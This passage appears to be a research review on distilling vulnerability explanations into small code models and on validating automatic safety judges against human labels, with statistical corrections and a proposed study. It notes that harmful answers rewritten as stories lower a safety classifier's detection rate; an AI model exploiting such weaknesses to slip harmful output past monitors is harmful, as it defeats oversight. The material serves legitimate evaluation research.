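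To check SecureBLEU, two software engineers rated 262 comments by one of the trained models for clarity, relevance, comprehensiveness and usefulness of the advice. Their ratings correlated at 0.75 with SecureBLEU and 0.40 with BLEU. The researchers chose the equal split between SecureBLEU's two sums by trying several splits on these same ratings, which probably inflated the 0.75 a little. Because all the comments came from one model, the result also does not show how well SecureBLEU works for comparing different models.

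Much of the improvement may come from checking the type of problem, which tests the model's verdict rather than its wording. If a type match alone predicted the ratings almost as well, counting correct verdicts would be simpler. SecureBLEU's other parts still have BLEU's weaknesses. For example, the reference might advise passing a user's input as a separate parameter "to prevent SQL injection". Advice to paste the input straight into the query "to prevent SQL injection" would be dangerous, but it would get full marks for that keyword.

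### Learning to explain known vulnerabilities

Other researchers train models on explanations of publicly known flaws. Du, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4 explain vulnerable functions using the official description of each flaw and its fix. To build VulLLM, they then used LoRA to train models, including Code Llama, on three tasks: labelling functions as vulnerable or not, pointing to the faulty lines, and writing explanations like GPT-4's.

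The 13-billion-weight version averaged an F1 of 64.2 on four datasets it had not trained on, compared with 59.1 for the best earlier model. F1 combines precision and recall, as it does in ROUGE-L. How much the two extra tasks contributed depended on whether the researchers also randomly replaced some names in the training code to discourage the model from memorising them.

| Average F1 on all six test datasets | Labels only | Labels, faulty lines and explanations |
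|---|---|---|
| With random renaming | 60.4 | 66.5 |
| Without renaming | 63.5 | 64.6 |

The extra tasks added 6 points in one case and 1 in the other. The researchers did not test explanations without the faulty lines, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown.

Weyssow and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. An open model with 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote two explanations for each of more than 18,000 functions, one supporting the correct label and one arguing for the wrong label. Smaller models from the same family then learned from both through LoRA. For a correct explanation y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

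−log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log[odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)]),

where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)), σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual loss for imitating a teacher's text. The second gets smaller as the student comes to favour the correct explanation over the wrong one.

This table shows the average F1 scores across Java, JavaScript, Python and C. It leaves out C#, which had only 23 vulnerable functions in the test.

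| Student's size (billions of weights) | Labels only | Correct explanations | Correct and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 75 | 78 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| 7 | 74 | 75 | 80 |

Half of the test functions were vulnerable, so a model that called every function vulnerable would score 67. Training a model to imitate correct explanations raised its score by only 1 to 3 points over training it on labels. Training it to reject wrong explanations as well added another 2 to 6 points. Kumar and Maarek's student model only learned to imitate its teacher's comments, and imitation gave the smaller improvement over labels here.

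The same researchers also retested VulLLM. On C functions, its precision was 48% and its recall 49%, no better than chance. A similar model from *Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which had been trained to detect, explain and fix flaws, labelled almost every function vulnerable. The new student models had an advantage in the retest because they had trained on functions from the same collection, but a model that has learned to explain vulnerabilities should still do better than chance.

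*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its 7-billion-parameter student was trained on the reasoning of two larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in the Code Llama study. With an agent that fetched related code, the student found 15 previously unknown flaws in real projects. A small distilled model can therefore do useful security work, at least when its training data is about security and it has access to code beyond a single function.

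### New code and rare flaws

Many of the datasets behind these results have serious faults. Ding and colleagues report that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, one of VulLLM's test sets, were actually vulnerable. Developers often change other functions in the update that fixes a flaw, and automatic labelling marks every changed function as vulnerable. In another dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples.

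PrimeVul has better labels and no such copies, and it tests models on newer code than they trained on. A 7-billion-parameter model with an F1 of 68 on BigVul scored 3 on PrimeVul. GPT-4 did no better than guessing when it had to tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. Those models are now old, and *VulInstruct* (2025) reports much better results on PrimeVul, with a precision of 56% and a recall of 38%, though this still leaves 62% of the flaws undetected.

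None of the studies of distilled explanations clearly separates training projects from test projects. VulLLM comes closest, with a test on a dataset from the Chromium browser and Debian software, which its developers chose because it came from different sources than their other datasets. VulLLM scored 64.5 on it, compared with 59.6 for the best earlier model tested. Weyssow and colleagues split their data by vulnerability rather than by project. Their 1.5-billion-weight student model caught 85% of the functions with vulnerabilities seen in training and 86% of those with new ones.

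On a separate set of hand-labelled Java functions, the same student caught 50 of 53 vulnerable functions. The published scores imply that it also flagged 14 of the 53 safe ones. False alarms at that rate become a serious problem when flaws are rare. With ten safe Java functions for every vulnerable one, the student's F1 fell to 39. If it still caught 92% of the flaws, as it had in the balanced test, only one alarm in four was correct. At PrimeVul's ratio of 33 to 1, about one in eleven would be correct.

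### Knowing more, or only answering differently?

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by changing how readily a model answers. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), fine-tuning raised the detection scores of Qwen3-4B by 28 to 42 percentage points. The share of functions on which the model gave a usable verdict also rose, from 37% to more than 91%. On one test, it improved almost equally on types of flaw that were in the training data and types that weren't, which suggests that it had mainly learned to give a verdict rather than to recognize particular flaws. Llama 3.1's scores mostly stayed the same or fell, in one case by 51 points.

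Training can also make a model flag code as vulnerable too readily. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that fine-tuning on C and C++ made a model flag more code in other languages, including safe code and types of flaw absent from its training. Someone who looked only at recall would mistake the extra flags for transfer.

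Written reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models trained to reason before answering handled altered code better but missed more flaws than models trained only to answer. So a student model that writes careful explanations may be a worse safeguard even if it gives fewer false alarms.

*Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) reports the largest improvement in verdict accuracy, with fine-tuning raising one model's score from 4.8% to 96.6%. This result provides the least evidence about detection, however, because the prompts already contained the correct verdict and the evidence for it. The researchers were testing whether the model could turn that information into a clear explanation, and a model can write a fluent security report about a flaw it would not have found.

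### What OpenAI's critic learned from people

The CriticGPT experiment of 2024 showed how much training on feedback can improve a large model. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a separate model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

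People preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% when it contained inserted bugs. The human critiques were written by experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than the contractors did, but less often than ChatGPT. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions had fewer invented bugs than the originals.

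Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests than critics whose training included inserted bugs, perhaps because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for. Kumar and Maarek's training data also had known bugs, but CriticGPT learned from human preferences, so its success does not show that distillation would work as well. The file-access flaw CriticGPT caught is a single example and does not show how often it finds security flaws.

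Later critic models rely less on people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic when its feedback helps another model correct its code. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses distillation to train small critics on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. These critics raised six coding agents' resolution rates on real software issues by 5.6 to 16.0%. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to give useful code feedback from a larger one, but it is little evidence about security, because an agent can resolve an issue with code that works but is unsafe.

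### From ordinary bugs to security flaws

Of existing studies, *SeRe* (2026) comes closest to testing transfer. It runs general code-review models, including CodeReviewer and LLaMA-Reviewer, on security-related reviews and compares them with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It doesn't compare them with the same models before code-review training, so it can't show whether that training helped.

In another indirect comparison, Liu and colleagues gave CodeReviewer, which had already been trained on general reviews, the same security examples as Code Llama. CodeReviewer reached 59% accuracy, compared with 70% for Code Llama after ordinary fine-tuning. CodeReviewer is much smaller, so its lower score doesn't prove that general review training is useless, but that training didn't make up for using a weaker model.

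The best evidence for transfer concerns repairing flaws. *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021) trained a model on general bug fixes and then on a small set of security fixes. This model repaired more vulnerabilities than one trained only on the security fixes, and it did better on almost all types of flaw than one trained only on the general fixes.

General review comments may prepare a model less well for finding security flaws than bug fixes do. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 430,000 review comments, of which less than 1% concerned security. According to *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation*, the usual training data contains many simple improvements to code structure and few difficult bugs. Existing systems typically recognise fewer than 5% of the cases that need a bug fix.

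Kumar and Maarek's examples all concern real bugs, but there are few of them, and beginners' mistakes rarely involve an attacker. Even training on far more code may not be enough. *To Err is Machine* (2024) found that Code Llama's specialised training on code had not substantially improved its ability to detect vulnerabilities.

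## How can one test whether an automatic score can replace human judgement on safety?

Researchers have to compare the automatic score's verdicts with those of qualified people on the same outputs, one by one. For a similarity score such as BERTScore, they must first choose a cut-off that turns the score into a verdict. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, warn against choosing a judge on the data used for the final test, because the chosen judge may have done best partly by luck. The same applies to choosing a cut-off.

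### What the comparison has to show

As with comments on code, an automatic score must be accurate on individual outputs as well as in ranking whole systems. A judge that wrongly flags a fifth of safe outputs can still rank several models correctly if its error rates are the same for each, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular answer should reach a user.

A test should report false negative and false positive rates separately. The false negative rate is usually harder to measure because harmful outputs are rare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) checked its judge against a human reading of 100 randomly chosen outputs. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a sample of that size contains about ten harmful ones. Even if the judge caught all ten, its false negative rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing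 with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% requires at least 59 harmful outputs with no misses, or 300 with no more than eight.

The error rates should also hold for every topic, style and model on which an organisation plans to use the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised its judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70% by keeping only the 41 kinds of request that the judges handled best. This selection makes sense for a benchmark that compares attacks, but a safety monitor has to handle whatever people ask.

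Finally, the human raters have to agree with one another. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and a rater mislabels 5% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the safe ones. The rater would label 14% of outputs harmful, but 32% of those would be safe, and a perfect automatic judge would appear to have missed them. Taking the majority verdict of three such raters would reduce this share to 6% if they make their mistakes independently.

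### How 10% can look like 29%

A judge's count of harmful outputs can be corrected if its error rates are known, even though many of its verdicts are wrong. Eiras and colleagues measured a false negative rate of 0.12 and a false positive rate of 0.22 for the HarmBench classifier. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a judge with these rates flags 88 of the harmful outputs and 198 of the 900 safe ones, so it reports that 28.6% are harmful.

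When the same classifier read answers rewritten as stories, it missed harmful outputs at a rate of 0.36 and wrongly flagged safe ones at a rate of 0.14. It would now flag 64 harmful outputs and 126 safe ones, and report 19.0% as harmful. The model would seem a third safer, although only its style had changed. The classifier would also seem more accurate, because its total is closer to the true one, although it would miss 36 harmful outputs instead of 12.

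Let q be the share of outputs that the judge flags. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The true share of harmful outputs is then

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It gives (0.286 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.066 / 0.66, or 10%, for the original answers and 0.05 / 0.50, also 10%, for the stories. The correction fails if the error rates were measured on text of the other style.

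| Outputs | Judge reports | Corrected with the original rates | Corrected with the story rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 28.6% | 10% | 29.2% |
| Stories | 19.0% | −4.5% | 10% |

Lee and colleagues would replace the −4.5% with zero, because a share can't be negative. An organisation that had measured its judge on ordinary answers would then conclude that a model writing harmful stories was perfectly safe.

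### When people alone do better

The error rates are themselves estimates. If people have labelled m₀ safe and m₁ harmful outputs to measure them, and the judge has labelled an unlimited number of others, the standard error of p is approximately

√[(1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1).

Eiras and colleagues had 50 outputs of each kind, which gives the corrected estimate of 10% a standard error of 8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 26%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because most outputs are safe. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 530 safe outputs.

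Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The interval is this narrow partly because the corrected estimate is zero, which cuts off the lower half. Other cases can need many more labels.

People who labelled 100 random outputs without using the judge would estimate the harmful share at 10%, plus or minus 6 points. With this judge and this share of harmful outputs, people working alone need less than a quarter as many labels for the same precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

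Feng and colleagues consider a different task, deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. They calculate how often the judge would flag outputs from a model at that limit, then lower this rate to allow for uncertainty. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge, and its original error rates, a limit of 10% becomes 28.6%. After allowing for 50 human labels of each kind, 10,000 judge labels and a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 19.9% of its outputs. This judge flags 22% of safe outputs, so even a model that wrote nothing harmful would fail. If people labelled 100 random outputs instead, they could pass a model if they found four or fewer harmful ones.

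### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to use both human labels and an automatic judge's labels. It takes the share of outputs the judge flags as harmful and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeds people on a sample labelled by both. Suppose people find 50 of 500 random outputs harmful, while the judge flags 143 of the same 500. The judge's excess is 93 out of 500, or 18.6 percentage points. If the judge flags 28.6% of another 10,000 outputs, the estimated share of harmful outputs is 28.6 − 18.6 = 10%.

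This method makes no assumptions about how the judge works, but in its basic form the labelled sample has to come from the same source as the other outputs. If half of the labelled sample were harmful, as in Eiras and colleagues' test, the judge would overstate the harmful share of that sample by only 5 points, and the estimate would be 23.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%, because it only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Neither method works if people label ordinary answers and the judge then scores stories.

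The judge's labels can make the estimate less precise. In the example with 500 human labels, adding them widens the interval from plus or minus 2.6 points to plus or minus 3.8. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving an inaccurate judge less weight, which narrows the interval to about plus or minus 2.4 points. The 10,000 judge labels then improve precision about as much as 110 extra human labels would.

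Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that explains why the gain is so small. However many outputs the judge labels, methods of this kind can reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by at most

ρ² = (sens + spec − 1)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)],

which is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Here it is 0.19. With WildGuard's error rates on the same answers, it would be 0.41.

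Shen and colleagues make the judge somewhat more useful by restricting its assumed error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. On SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. The reduction was about 30% when they had few human labels and also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. If the range is wrong, the restriction biases the estimate. When 10% of outputs are harmful, an error in the assumed false positive rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

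*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) instead discards the judge's labels where a classifier predicts that people would disagree. Other methods correct for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but this can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length lowered a judge's score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, because people also preferred longer ones. A long answer to a dangerous request may contain more usable steps, so correcting for length could hide real harm.

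### Comparing two models

A comparison between models is less reliable than an estimate for one model. Suppose one model writes ordinary answers, 10% of them harmful, and another writes stories, 20% of them harmful. The judge labels 28.6% of the answers and 24.0% of the stories as harmful, so the second model looks safer even though it produces harmful text twice as often.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but a judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, and the correction magnified this mismatch because it divides by a small number,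 the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model, and to weaken their claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether learning to give code feedback helps a model judge safety by comparing three versions of one small open model. They would leave one untouched, train the second on code feedback, and train the third on safety verdicts with short explanations. DeepSeek-R1 could write both sets of training texts, with people checking them. Both trained versions should have the same number of examples and the same LoRA settings.

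Both training sets should include cases with nothing wrong, so that neither version learns to find fault with everything. All three versions should also get the same prompt with balanced examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted far too many answers when most of its examples showed accepted ones, which inflated accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Including examples would also make the comparison fairer to the untouched version, since three examples were enough to give Code Llama much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

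Each version would do three tasks:

- **Code feedback:** real beginners' programs, half of them correct.
- **Security review:** functions with known flaws and their repaired versions, from projects absent from the training data.
- **Harmful content:** answers by several other models on a range of topics, written as ordinary prose, lists and stories.

Each version would give a verdict and a written reason for every item. At least two experts in the relevant field would label the item without seeing any verdicts, and a third would settle disagreements. The experts would also rate the reasons in random order, without knowing which version wrote them, as the programming teachers did in the study by Lee Solano and colleagues. All four teachers in that study rated the same 20 examples to measure agreement. If 10% of outputs were harmful, 20 random outputs would contain only about two harmful ones,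 so a safety study needs a larger shared set with more harmful cases.

The researchers would then calculate BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore for every written reason, comparing it with references by experts who had not seen the models' text. A second set of references, written by DeepSeek-R1, would help to separate quality from style. If a version's scores rose only against the DeepSeek-R1 references, it would probably have learned its teacher's style.

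### Which results would show transfer

Skill would have transferred if the version trained on code feedback missed fewer harmful answers than the untouched version without raising more false alarms.

| Result for the version trained on code feedback | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Misses less harm, with no more false alarms | The skill transferred to harmful content |
| Misses less harm, but false alarms rise by as much | It flags more answers without telling them apart better |
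| Improves on security review but not on harmful content | The skill transferred only within code |
| Improves on neither, while the safety-trained version improves on harmful content | No sign of transfer |

If the safety-trained version also failed to improve on harmful content, the training or the test would probably be flawed, and the study could not rule out transfer.

The researchers would measure the metric gap by calculating, within each version and task, how often a reason the experts called right scores higher than one they called wrong. A figure near 50% on both code feedback and harmful content would show that the gap extends from the first task to the second. If the figure were high for code feedback but near 50% for harmful content, the scores would have a problem specific to safety. High figures on both would count against a large gap. Training on code feedback would also reveal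 the gap if it raised a version's average BERTScore on harmful content while the experts found its reasons no more accurate.

### How many items it would take

Suppose the untouched version misses 30% of harmful answers and training on code feedback lowers this to 20%. Both versions judge the same answers, so only the answers they disagree on provide evidence of a difference. If they disagree on 20 to 30% of the harmful answers, the study needs about 155 to 235 harmful answers for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take about 600 to 950.

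A reasonable plan is to use 300 faulty or harmful items and 300 sound ones for each task, or 1,800 in total. With 100 harmful answers in each style, a false negative rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect an increase as large as the HarmBench classifier's on stories, but not a small one.

If 10% of answers are harmful, finding 300 harmful ones could mean reading about 3,000 random answers. Reading only the answers a judge has flagged would leave out the harm it missed. Researchers could instead take more answers from models that seldom refuse, then use the measured error rates to calculate how each version would perform when harm is rare.

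Three versions would write 5,400 reasons about the 1,800 items. If experts can't rate them all, they could usefully rate 200 randomly chosen reasons per version and task, or 1,800 in total. If each sample of 200 had similar numbers of right and wrong reasons, it would be enough to estimate how often a right reason outscores a wrong one to within about 7 percentage points. Repeating the training several times would show whether the result depended on one lucky run. This would add little human work, because the researchers could check the new verdicts against the labels they already had.
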